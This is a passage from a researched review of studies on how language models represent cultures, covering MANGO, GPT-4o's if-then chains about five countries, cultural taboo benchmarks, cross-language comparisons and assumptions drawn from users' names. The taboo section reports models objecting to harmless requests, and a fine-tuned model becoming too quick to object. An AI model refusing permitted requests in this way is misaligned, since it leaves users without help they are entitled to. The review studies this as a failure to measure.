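| Ethnic groups | Amazonian tribes, 143 | Inuit communities, 101 | Maori culture, 73 |

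About one in 18 entries is about the United States, 64 times as many as are about Christianity. The three religions together make up 0.2% of the catalogue.

The demand for contrasts probably explains part of the American lead. A prompt about Japan produced a statement about tipping in the United States, and a prompt about chopsticks produced one about "Western countries", where people supposedly find them exotic. Each answer needed a second group, so if GPT-3.5 kept using the same few for comparison, their entries would pile up whatever the subject. Many of those entries would reveal little about the group they are filed under, just as knowing that Americans seldom use chopsticks reveals little about American life. The United States may therefore have less real coverage than its 9,097 entries suggest, though surely still more than any other group.

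The paper lists "Islamic countries" as a religion, although the label refers to places. It excludes Muslims in India and France and includes Christians in Egypt. Some statements about Muslim customs may also be filed under Saudi Arabia or Indonesia, so the count of 121 may understate what the catalogue contains about Islam. The label is still awkward for anyone looking for what Muslims do because of their religion. "Amazonian tribes" is a cruder label, since it groups many separate peoples together, with 143 statements for all of them.

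Nguyen and colleagues report that MANGO covers about 11,000 cultures, compared with 400 in CANDLE. Much of that increase comes from different names for the same group, such as "Japan", "Japanese" and "Japanese culture". After filtering, the assertions used 14,298 group names, which the clustering program sorted into 1,610 clusters, or about nine names per cluster. The figure of 1,610 is probably closer to the number of distinct groups, although the program compares wording and may have merged some peoples who consider themselves distinct. Some names, such as "Desert cultures", do not refer to a culture in the ordinary sense.

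The catalogue averages only 15 statements for each of its 11,000 names. The United States, Japan, India and "Western countries" together account for 14% of the statements, so a typical name probably has fewer than 15. MANGO mentions far more groups than CANDLE, but it has far too few statements about most of them to describe how people eat, dress, marry and worship.

### Thirty-six raters

The team compared MANGO with CANDLE and with two older collections, StereoKG and Quasimodo, which draw on questions that people asked online. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 300 statements from each source, again with three workers per statement and scores from 0 to 2.

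| Collection | Statements | Cultural relevance | Stereotype avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoKG | 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Quasimodo | 131,000 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| CANDLE | 60,000 | 1.59 | 1.65 |
| MANGO, all | 167,000 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| MANGO, most frequent | 60,000 | 1.71 | 1.76 |

For cultural relevance, the form asked whether the statement was factually accurate and reflected the group's customs and values, which is close to a test of plausibility. For stereotype avoidance, it asked whether the statement was neutral and avoided perpetuating stereotypes.

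MANGO scored clearly higher than the two older collections. Its lead over CANDLE is statistically significant by the team's test but small, at 0.06, or 3% of the scale. The most frequent entries scored slightly higher than the catalogue as a whole, so frequency seems somewhat useful for ranking.

The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level, was 0.42 for cultural relevance and 0.23 for stereotype avoidance. The raters also had little time. The team estimated two minutes for a page of five statements with three questions about each, or eight seconds per answer. It told raters to spend "a quick minute" on a Google search for any statement they did not recognise, so looking up two of the five would have taken the full two minutes.

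Just 36 people did this work. According to *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018), Americans and Indians make up over 80% of the workers on Mechanical Turk. In surveys from early 2016 cited by Pew Research Center, 80% of workers were in the United States, 16% in India and 4% elsewhere. By those proportions, all but one or two of the 36 would have been American or Indian.

Such a panel can reasonably judge a statement about Thanksgiving or Diwali. For a statement about Inuit hunting, it can mostly judge whether the statement resembles what outsiders have heard, so it may rate a familiar error above an accurate statement that is new to it. The problem is worse for stereotypes, because people are less likely to notice stereotypes they share. If Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, as planned according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21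 years*, nobody can now repeat the ratings there with a better panel.

### Prompts that ask for a difference

One objection to MANGO is that its prompts encourage stereotypes. A model that has to state how two cultures differ cannot answer that they are much the same, so it will tend to exaggerate small differences and repeat well-known ones. The most frequent concepts are consistent with this objection. Hospitality (349 entries) and personal space (338), both common topics in travel advice, rank next after family and tea. "Spicy food" has 148 entries, one fewer than "food". "Traditional clothing" has 180, while ordinary clothing is not among the leading concepts.

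Nguyen and colleagues reply, in effect, that people dealing with someone from another culture need to know the differences. An American visiting Tokyo, for example, doesn't need to be told that Japanese people also pay for dinner. One of the team's research questions was whether MANGO avoids undue stereotypes. Their evidence that the contrasts did no harm is that raters scored MANGO higher than CANDLE on both stereotype avoidance and relevance. They also warn that people could use the catalogue to reinforce stereotypes or to discriminate, and advise against putting it into a product without weighing the risks.

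The ratings are weak support on this point. Raters agreed least about stereotype avoidance, most of them were outsiders, and a flattering stereotype can easily pass as neutral. One MANGO entry describes Bedouins as known for their nomadic life, hospitality and skill at surviving in the desert. The description is not insulting, but many Bedouins live in towns. A better test would be to run the same prompts with and without asking for a contrast, and have members of each group rate the results. The reply that contrast is useful is stronger, at least for practical matters like tipping. Whether it is fair to favor contrast is a separate question.

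### The bill in Tokyo

In a second test, the team checked whether the catalogue improves conversation. GPT-3.5 invented short scenes in which two people from different cultures meet, and wrote the first three lines of dialogue. A model then wrote the next line, either from the scene alone or with the two most relevant MANGO statements added.

In one scene, John, an American, is paying for dinner with his friend Kenji in Tokyo. The bill is 8,000 yen and John decides to leave 10,000. Without the MANGO statement about tipping, GPT-3.5 had Kenji thank John for a very generous tip. When given the statement, it had Kenji tell John there was no need to tip. GPT-3.5 had itself supplied that statement nine times, but did not use it in a scene that didn't mention whether people tip in Japan.

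The team ran 100 scenes with each of GPT-3.5, Mistral's largest model and Google's Bard. With all three, raters preferred the lines written with MANGO's help for specificity, cultural sensitivity and overall quality. Only the GPT-3.5 result shows a model benefiting from its own statements, since the other two may have learned something new. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3's own sentences did not improve its score on a culture quiz. But a reminder adds little when a quiz question already points to the relevant fact, and nothing in John and Kenji's conversation prompts the model to consider etiquette.

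The experiment has some weaknesses. Only the prompt with MANGO statements included an instruction to make the reply "more culturally realistic", so the instruction may account for part of the gain. The raters saw only scenes for which the catalogue had something relevant. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.02, barely above chance. In one scene a Tunisian visitor celebrates a birthday in Tokyo, and the added statement is that the Japanese mark birthdays with "symbolic rituals" and traditional ceremonies. This makes an ordinary birthday sound exotic, but all three raters preferred the reply based on it.

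When GPT-3.5 wrote entire dialogues, raters preferred the version with MANGO statements in 44.7% of comparisons and the plain version in 40.7%, a small gap that could easily be chance with 300 judgments. The source of the statements didn't matter much either. In a direct comparison of single lines, MANGO and CANDLE tied at 46% each on overall quality.

Newer models show the same broad result. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) found that models did better on cross-cultural tasks when researchers supplied cultural knowledge, and that models with 14 billion parameters gained more than smaller ones.

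### Recognising a taboo and respecting it

John's tip is a minor matter, but the same failure can cause real offence. In China, saying that a man wears a green hat means his partner has been unfaithful, so a green hat is a terrible present. A model may answer correctly when someone asks whether a green hat is an acceptable gift, yet still help a user choose a stylish one for a Chinese friend.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested for this directly. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories, using travel sites, cultural guides and similar pages. They kept a taboo if an authoritative source or at least two statements supported it, and three experts then checked it. From these taboos they derived three kinds of question, in English, Chinese and Spanish:

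- 6,889 yes-or-no questions about the taboo itself, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat.
- 4,415 trap questions, which ask for help with something that would break the taboo without mentioning that it exists.
- 4,547 questions in which the act is harmless, such as giving a green hat to a Saudi, to catch models that object to everything.

The team tested 12 models. In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 76% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but failed on 71% of the traps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lowest rates of needless objection, at 11%, but failed on 87% of the traps. Across all models and languages, the failure rate on traps ranged from 63% to 92%.

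For two models, the team also matched the answers taboo by taboo. The table gives the results in English as percentages.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the taboo and respected it | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Recognised the taboo but violated it | 68.2 | 63.2 |
| Did not recognise the taboo and violated it | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Did not recognise the taboo but gave a safe answer | 1.2 | 3.0 |

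Recognising a taboo seems to have made almost no difference to whether a model violated it. GPT-4o-mini violated 71% of the taboos it recognised and 73% of those it did not. For Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were 69% and 62%. These comparisons are rough because there were few unrecognised taboos.

The failure rates do not estimate how often a model gives offence in ordinary use. Annotators had instructions to delete any trap question that did not make the model violate the taboo. This raises the rates and may also hide a benefit of knowledge, because the questions to delete included those a model handled well because of what it knew. The scoring was also strict, since GPT-4o, acting as judge, was to count an answer as a violation if it avoided the harmful request but did not point out the problem. One example question given to the program that generated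 the traps asks for a story in which two people smoke in a Spanish café, which few readers would find disrespectful.

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCultureSafe*, found a similar separation with a different method. They wrote multiple-choice questions about customs in 22 countries, along with loaded requests about the same customs, such as one to criticise ancestor worship in Vietnam. Three small models got 81% to 89% of the multiple-choice questions right, but averaged only 54 to 60 out of 100 for respectful answers. The correlation between the two scores was close to zero for each model. This may be partly because the models did well on nearly every custom, leaving too little variation in knowledge to show a correlation.

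These tests may also overstate what the models know, since recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), which concerns a people of south-eastern Nigeria, found that models scored much higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, and attributes the gap to pattern matching in the multiple-choice format. If that is right, the models lack some of the knowledge they seem to have but not use.

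It cannot account for the whole gap, though, because models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement, which have a right answer in each country. A user gives a hint, such as mentioning a purchase from the French shop Fnac, and later asks for the temperature shown in a picture. After one hint, the best models of each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of unit improved much more slowly. When instructed to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models closed the gap between the two. The instruction contained no facts about France, so these models must already have had the knowledge they needed.

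Training can have a similar effect. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that refuse a harmful request, explain the taboo and suggest an alternative. When they used only trap questions, the model became too quick to object and its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 76% to 69%. Adding answers based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, prevented this. In English, the mixed training cut the share of taboos the model recognised but violated from 63% to 22%.

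Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, only on examples about Chinese culture. Its respect score rose by 12.6 points for China, 11.7 for Ethiopia and 14.7 for Japan, while its knowledge scores hardly changed. The model probably picked up a general habit of explaining a custom before judging it, since examples about China could not have taught it Ethiopian customs. The respect score does not measure whether its explanations of those customs were correct.

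## GPT-4o on daily life in five countries, in English and in local languages

MANGO's entries are separate facts, such as the one about tipping in Japan, but much of daily life happens in sequences. A list of facts about Indonesian weddings does not show how a couple gets from the proposal to the ceremony. In January 2026, Tonga and colleagues published a study in which GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, wrote if-then statements that link into chains, covering China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. For every country except England, GPT-4o wrote one set in English and another in the local language, so the study also tests which language draws out more cultural knowledge from a model.

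Junior Tonga explains in *AI models are becoming cultural archives* that people who write about their own society take certain causes and effects for granted, and that a model trained on their text may have absorbed the same assumptions. The article comes from MBZUAI, the university in Abu Dhabi where the project began.

### How a chain grows

Each statement connects two actions by one of five relations. The examples are from the paper.

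- What the person will want to do next: someone who buys groceries will want to cook.
- What happens to the person as a result: someone who gives a gift gets thanked.
- What the person has to do first: before cooking a meal, they gather ingredients.
- What other people will want to do next: if someone calls the police, the police will want to send officers.
- How the action affects other people: if someone insults them, they feel angry.

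The team asked GPT-4o for as many statements as possible on each of 65 subjects, from breakfast to inheritance. Over three rounds, GPT-4o then expanded the statements about what people would want to do next. In each round it added steps between a statement's two actions and suggested what might follow the second. If a new action closely resembled one already in the collection, a program substituted the old one, which allowed chains to join. It kept at most six continuations of any action for the next round.

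The paper illustrates this with breakfast in Indonesia. An invented chain on the same subject might start from "If Sari buys nasi uduk (rice cooked in coconut milk) at a street stall, she will want to eat it with her family." GPT-4o might fill in that she carries it home and sets out plates, and continue with the family clearing the table. The result is a chain of five actions:

buys nasi uduk → carries it home → sets out plates → eats with her family → clears the table

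Only the first action is recognisably Indonesian. The others are there because a chain needs them.

The final collection has 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the four other languages. GPT-4o produced nearly three times as many statements about Japan in English as in Japanese, although the instructions were the same.

### True, but true of everyone

For each country, two native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years judged statements from 50 chains per language. They answered yes or no on three criteria. A statement was correct if both actions made sense and the relation accurately described their link. It was culturally relevant if it was specific to the country. A chain was coherent if its steps followed logically without contradiction. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

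| Country and language | Correct | Culturally relevant | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6 | 40.0 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 86.9 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 85.2 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 89.2 | 56.9 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8 | 13.4 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 88.3 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0 | 40.0 | 72.2 |
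| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7 | 42.1 | 73.9 |

Correctness is above 80% in every case except Indonesian, while cultural relevance ranges from 13% to 81%. The tests of GPT-3 showed a similar gap between plausibility and distinctiveness. In Arabic, five in six of GPT-4o's statements about Egypt were correct, but Egyptian raters judged only about one in seven to be specific to Egypt. Correctness is an even easier test to pass than plausibility, because a statement like "before cooking a meal, one gathers ingredients" is correct without making any claim about Egypt.

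Some of the blandness comes from the format. The raters judged whole chains, including connecting steps such as setting out plates, so even a chain about a very local custom would contain statements that apply anywhere. But the English and Arabic statements about Egypt both included connecting steps, so the format cannot explain why the English ones did so much better.

England has the highest score for correctness but one of the lowest for relevance, perhaps because English customs seem universal. White wedding dresses, for example, have spread so widely that an English rater may no longer think of them as English. GPT-4o may also describe an English breakfast simply as breakfast, but add local detail when the breakfast is Japanese. Treating one culture as the unstated normal case is known as markedness. The ratings don't distinguish the raters' habits from the model's. Indonesia also scored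 low for relevance, at 40.0% in English, so a country can get a low score even if its customs haven't spread worldwide. Indonesians share many customs with Malaysians and with Muslims elsewhere, and with a yes-or-no label, a custom shared with one neighbour gets the same "no" as one shared with everybody.

There were only ten raters, two for each country. Comparisons between countries are shaky because each pair may have had its own idea of what counts as specific. Comparisons between languages are safer because the same pair judged both the English and local-language sets for its country. The paper gives no measure of agreement between raters. It also has only one main model, GPT-4o. The team tried Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on China and Indonesia but dropped it when GPT-4o did better.

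For each country except England, native speakers also checked 30 statements about weddings and deaths in each language for stereotypes. They reported a stereotype in 20% of their judgments on Japan in Japanese and 8% in English. For the other countries, the share was 5% or less.

### Where English did better

Across the four countries with both English and local-language versions, an average of 63% of the English statements were culturally relevant, compared with 43% of the local-language ones. On average, 86% of the English statements and 81% of the local-language ones were correct. Indonesia was the only country where the local-language statements were more often relevant, but the two-point difference could easily be chance.

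Tonga and colleagues report that English was also better on average for coherence, but this holds only if the average includes England, which has only an English version. Without England, the local languages are slightly ahead, at 72% to 70%. Chains about Japan and Indonesia were more coherent in the local language, by 21 points for Japan. The Japanese chains were on average less than a quarter as long as the English chains about Japan, which left far fewer places for them to go wrong. But length cannot fully explain the results, because the English chains about Egypt were also long and nearly all coherent.

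Tonga and colleagues attribute the English advantage to a shortage of training text in other languages. For Egypt, the team's use of Modern Standard Arabic may also have contributed. It is the formal written language of the whole Arab world, and text in it is often about Arab or Muslim life in general, so a model continuing such text would tend to write things that are as true of Jordan as of Egypt.

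### Fifty words about dinner

A larger study, which did not use human ratings, also found an advantage for English. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about people from 19 countries and regions. A typical prompt asked for about 50 words on a person from China having dinner. Other prompts were about drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. Each model answered every prompt 500 times.

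GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, picked out the dishes, garments, titles and so on. A program then looked them up in Wikidata, a free database that often records where a thing comes from. This allowed the team to compute four measures:

- Granularity is the share of items that are specific, such as spaghetti as opposed to "pasta dishes".
- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Culture specificity is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt.
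- Culture consensus is the overlap between the items a model mentions in two languages, divided by all the items it mentions in either.

Suppose three German texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Diversity is 3, and culture specificity is two thirds because *The Hobbit* is British.

Naming a country raised culture specificity most when the prompt was in English, for nearly all countries and models. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, naming Japan raised the share of Japanese items by 22 percentage points in English and 13 in Japanese. These gains overstate the advantage of English for this model, because they are measured against a prompt that names no country, and such a prompt in Japanese already produced 9% Japanese items. Adding the gain to the starting point gives about 22% in both languages. By the same calculation, English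 is still ahead for ten other countries, while the local language is ahead for Turkey, Germany and Taiwan.

Naming the United States in an English prompt added only four points, and naming Canada added three. These small gains resemble the low score for England, although the gains for Argentina and the United Arab Emirates were also small.

English did less well on the other measures. Models mentioned an average of 26.5 different items when writing about a country in its own language, compared with 23.6 in other languages. When DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, wrote in English about an American's favourite book, it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. The answer is specific, but readers learn almost nothing from it about what Americans read. Granularity depended more on the language of the prompt than on the country, and for most models it was higher in Chinese than in English.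 Zhao and colleagues add that a higher score is not always better, since a text full of local names may be hard for an outsider to follow.

The method may also favour English slightly. The program looked for each item under its name in the language of the text and then under its English name, so a Thai dish without a Thai entry in Wikidata could go uncounted. Languages with little text online are missing. Zhao and colleagues had planned to include Hausa and Yoruba, two major languages of Nigeria, but the open models' text was often incoherent or unrelated to the prompt.

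### Questions that local people answered

Results differ when local people supply the correct answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung et al., 2026) describes a competition on everyday knowledge that covered 33 language-culture pairs. The questions cover topics such as the most common snack for schoolchildren. For each pair, at least five native speakers answered from their own experience, without search engines or language models.

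In one part of the competition, a system had to produce a short answer that matched one of theirs. The organisers also ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a simple prompt. The table shows the percentage of its answers that matched for the newly added places where the organisers asked questions in both English and a local language.

| Place and local language | Local language | English | Difference |
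|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 | +12.4 |
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 | +11.2 |
| Saudi Arabia, Arabic | 61.4 | 54.4 | +7.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 | +6.4 |
| Taiwan, Mandarin | 63.4 | 57.4 | +6.0 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2 | 57.0 | +3.2 |
| Philippines, Tagalog | 64.4 | 61.2 | +3.2 |
| Sweden, Swedish | 61.6 | 59.0 | +2.6 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 | −7.6 |
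| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2 | 61.2 | −8.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 | −8.8 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 | −12.2 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 | −19.0 |

GPT-4.1 answered better in the local language for some places, including Japan and Egypt, where GPT-4o wrote more specific statements in English. GPT-4.1 did clearly better in English than in Irish or Basque, which have few speakers and little text online. It also did better in English for Ecuador and Morocco, although Spanish and Arabic are major languages. A model asked in Spanish may draw on habits in Spain or Mexico, and one asked in Arabic may draw on those in Egypt or the Gulf.

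The automatic scoring is rough because answers had to match word for word after some clean-up of endings and accents. This penalises languages with many word forms. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, the score was 18 percentage points higher than the automatic one. The figures for answers in languages like Arabic may therefore be too low.

In the other part, which was only in English, systems chose among four answers that reflected different countries or regions. GPT-4.1 averaged 93% on these questions, compared with 59.5% on short answers. For Morocco, it chose the correct answer 85% of the time but gave a matching short answer in English just 43% of the time.

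### Knowing the language and knowing the culture

A model may do badly in a local language because it knows little about the culture or because it handles the language poorly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked cultural questions in the local language and in English, did the same with general questions that need no local knowledge, and computed

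knowledge gap = (local score − English score on cultural questions) − (local score − English score on general questions).

The scores come from a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question. On general questions, English was ahead by 0.79 on average, enough to raise a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% in the local language to 69% in English. Results on cultural questions were mixed. Chinese was ahead of English by 0.48 on cultural questions and behind by 0.44 on general ones, so its knowledge gap is 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92. The gap favoured the local language in 98% of model and language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models reach local knowledge more easily through the local language, but that weak language skills often hide this.

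Translation could produce the same pattern. The team translated the cultural questions from the local language into English, while the general questions came from a collection that had been translated from English into the local languages. If translation makes questions slightly less clear, the model would score lower in English on the cultural questions and lower in the local language on the general ones. The knowledge gap would then be positive even if the model's knowledge were equally accessible in both languages. Native speakers discarded poor translations, so the effect may be small, but the design cannot rule it out.

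Even without the subtraction, the newer models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered cultural questions better in the local language for most of the 13 languages. English may have had an advantage in the earlier studies partly because older and smaller models had weaker language skills.

Sometimes models lack the knowledge in both languages. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, six of eight models did poorly in both English and Igbo, with no significant difference in cultural knowledge between the two. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Igbo, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.24 in English on a scale from 0 to 1.

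Other tests give mixed results on whether models do better in English or in local languages. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating questions into English lowered accuracy by eight points, to 36%. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the emotional reactions of people from different cultures, two fairly small models did better in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports nearly identical average scores for cultural sensitivity, but the local language scored higher for Spain, France and Germany, and English scored higher for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. The paper suggests that much detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English.

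That suggestion may help explain why English does better in free writing than in answering questions. People who write about Japan in English often write for outsiders, so they mention what outsiders would find different. Japanese people writing for each other in Japanese have less reason to mention that everyone takes off their shoes at the door. A model asked to write about Japan in English would then produce more statements that set Japan apart, even if it can answer a question about Japanese snacks better in Japanese. If so, there should also be more stereotypes in English, but the small check by Tonga and colleagues found fewer.

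### Lending the statements to smaller models

Tonga and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's statements could help 12 smaller models answer multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. Each model answered with and without relevant statements or a chain in its prompt. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for questions in English.

| Added to the prompt | Indonesian culture | Arab culture |
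|---|---|---|
| Five MANGO statements | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Five if-then statements in English | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| One chain in English | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Five if-then statements in the local language | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| One chain in the local language | +1.2 | −1.2 |

These averages are close to zero, but the models differed widely. With Arabic statements, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49% to 60% on the Arab questions, while an assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49% to 37%. Several models scored about 34% with or without help, the level expected from guessing among three options. When the questions were in Arabic, every kind of help lowered the average.

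The benefit was clearer in stories. Three small models wrote five-sentence stories set in China, Indonesia or Egypt, and two raters scored them from 1 to 10. For stories in English, adding a chain raised cultural relevance for every model and country, by an average of 1.1 points. MANGO statements raised it by only 0.2. A chain gives a story local detail and also a sequence of events, which is little help in answering a multiple-choice question. According to the paper's abstract, English chains produced the largest gains. That is true of the stories but not of the questions, where statements and chains in the local language did best.

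Stories in local languages improved less consistently. Llama's Indonesian stories gained 1.6 points for relevance, but its Arabic stories gained none. The Arabic stories scored only about 2 out of 10 for fluency, so the model could hardly have used an Egyptian custom even when the prompt supplied one.

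## What models assume from a nationality or a name

People often mention a nationality or a name in passing when they ask for a story, a dinner idea or a picture. The response can show what the model associates with a group, even though the person didn't ask about the group or its culture.

*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, tested GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. All three models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the test is simple and newer studies have found similar patterns.

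### The Algerian neighbour

The models completed sentences about an imaginary neighbour, such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The prompts covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics: food, clothing, music, instruments, exercise, films and shows, front-door pictures, and front-door statues. The team collected 100 completions from each model for each combination of place and topic, 264,000 in all.

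Earlier projects had asked models to list facts about a culture. Li and colleagues wanted to measure biases in how a model words a sentence, which they argue lists cannot reveal. They counted two signs of markedness: the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, and an explanation in brackets. They illustrate both with answers about the Algerian neighbour's dinner.

| Answer | Sign of markedness |
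|---|---|
| couscous and Merguez sausages | None |
| traditional Algerian cuisine | "Traditional" and the culture's name |
| harira (a rich lentil soup) | Explanation in brackets |

In Mistral's answers, English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries had the fewest of these signs on every topic. Eastern Europe, the Baltic states, the Middle East, most of Asia and a group labelled "African-Islamic" had more. (That label is a loose one, since the group includes Zambia and Rwanda, which are mostly Christian.)

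GPT-4 marked its answers far more often than the other two models. Nearly all its answers about clothing in "African-Islamic", Central Asian and South Asian countries contained "traditional" or the culture's name. In 100 attempts at describing a Kazakh neighbour's clothing, it almost always used one of these words.

When the prompt gave no nationality, the signs almost disappeared. Most combinations of model and topic had no more than three per 100 answers, and the highest count was ten, for GPT-4 on food. The contrast is slightly exaggerated, because a prompt without a nationality contains no culture's name for the model to repeat. Comparisons between nationalities do not have this problem.

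When prompts named no nationality, the items in the answers overlapped most with those GPT-4 and Mistral gave for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic neighbours. The paper's chart covers only musical instruments, so it is unclear how strongly this holds for food and clothes. An item can also overlap without being particularly Western. For example, Mistral linked swimming to 46 nationalities.

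Another weakness of the word count is that it includes generic answers such as "traditional Algerian cuisine", which is marked but names no dish. GPT-4 may have used such phrases partly because nothing more specific was likely enough to come next. The number of different items a model named also varied by region, and was loosely related to how often web text mentions the culture.

### Accurate but written for outsiders

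A marked answer can be accurate. Harira is a rich soup that often contains lentils, and many Algerians eat it. But the explanation is written as if for a reader who has never heard of harira, and who is therefore probably not Algerian. A single explanation like this hardly matters, but a model that regularly explains harira and never lasagne treats Italians as part of its audience and Algerians as people the audience reads about.

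The word "traditional" can have a similar effect. Someone in Algiers who makes couscous after work is cooking an ordinary dinner, but calling the meal traditional associates it with the past and suggests that modern life happens elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe this as othering, which means defining one's own group by contrast with outsiders.

One could reply that explaining harira is simply helpful, since the prompts were in English and most readers of English do not know the dish. The wording of the prompt is also a reason to explain, since hardly anyone in Algiers would mention that their neighbour is Algerian.

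The bracketed explanations seem to depend at least partly on what readers are likely to know, which is a good defence of them. Mistral's answers about East Asian countries were heavily marked overall but had few bracketed explanations, probably because English readers already know about sushi and kimonos. A better test would use equally obscure dishes, to see whether a model explains cullen skink, a Scottish fish soup, as readily as harira.

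The defence does not work for "traditional", because the word explains nothing. "Traditional Algerian cuisine" is less informative than "couscous", even to a reader unfamiliar with Algeria.

### Nine hundred first names

An assistant that knew a user was Algerian could leave out the explanation of harira, and it might try to guess the user's nationality from their name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how much a first name changes a model's advice in *Presumed Cultural Identity*. They point out that models often have the user's name. OpenAI found that it was the most common single item among ChatGPT's stored memories.

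The team took the 30 most popular first names among Facebook users in each of 30 countries, half male and half female. They began each conversation with "My name is [name]" and a request for help, then asked about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals without mentioning a country. All the conversations were in English. The main experiment used four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo, Aya Expanse 32B and a small DeepSeek model.

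Another language model judged whether each answer leaned towards a particular culture, based mainly on the first suggestion. An answer with suggestions from several cultures did not count. The judge agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 300 answers. The team then computed

effect of the name = (share of answers leaning towards the name's culture) − (share leaning towards the same culture when the prompt gives no name).

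The share of clothing suggestions from the name's country rose from 0.1% without a name to 5% with one. For traditions and rituals, the share rose from 6.1% to 9.8%, and it also rose for food and drink. The effect was strongest for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States, with values between 20% and 35%, and it was also strong for Russian names. With Canadian, Swiss and Swedish names, Llama and Aya gave slightly fewer suggestions from those countries than with no name.

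Many names are common in more than one country, and the models did not treat those countries equally.

| Name | Share of answers leaning towards each country |
|---|---|
| Mark | United States 10.1%, United Kingdom 5.6%, Ireland 3.0%, Canada 1.0% |
| Maria | Mexico 11.5%, United States 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Peru 2.0%, Portugal 0.8% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
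| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

In a related test, Pawar and colleagues asked models to list the countries a name might come from, and then to choose one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models included Canada in the list but chose another country, usually the United States. The figure was 55% for both Brazil and the United Kingdom, and 20% for Italy. The researchers call this the flattening of cultural identities.

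Some of what models assume from a name reflects population size. The United States has more than eight times as many people as Canada, so it is the better guess for someone called Mark. But a model that always makes the most likely guess will be wrong about nearly every Canadian.

### When a guess becomes a stereotype

Pawar and colleagues give the examples of a model suggesting sushi to a user named Takashi and tacos to one named María. Some users would welcome these suggestions as personalisation, and others would be annoyed. The researchers consider the line between personalisation and harmful bias a value judgement that depends on context.

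How much a model assumes about a user's culture should depend on how strong the evidence is. If a user named Takashi says he grew up in Osaka and misses his mother's cooking, it is sensible to suggest Japanese recipes. Suggesting them because of his name alone is stereotyping, since he may be a Brazilian whose great-grandparents emigrated from Japan.

The subject of the question matters too. In an earlier version of the paper, Pawar and colleagues found that questions containing the word "tradition" produced a disproportionate share of the culturally slanted answers. People who ask about wedding traditions may well want to hear about their own. But names made the largest relative difference in answers about clothing, and a cultural guess is harder to justify when someone asks what to wear to work.

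A wrong guess does little harm if the Japanese dish is one of five varied suggestions, or if the assistant mentions its assumption so that Takashi can correct it. Pawar and colleagues recommend being open about such assumptions. A wrong guess does more harm when the whole answer is based on it and the assistant doesn't say so, because Takashi can't tell what the assistant would have suggested to someone else.

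Most answers in the experiment ignored the name. About 7% leaned towards a culture when the name was common in only one country in the study, and 4% when several countries shared it. A smaller run with GPT-4o-mini gave similar results. All of these models are small or dated, and each conversation was a single question, so the study does not show how a current assistant uses a name it has stored for months.

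### Chalets and pyramids

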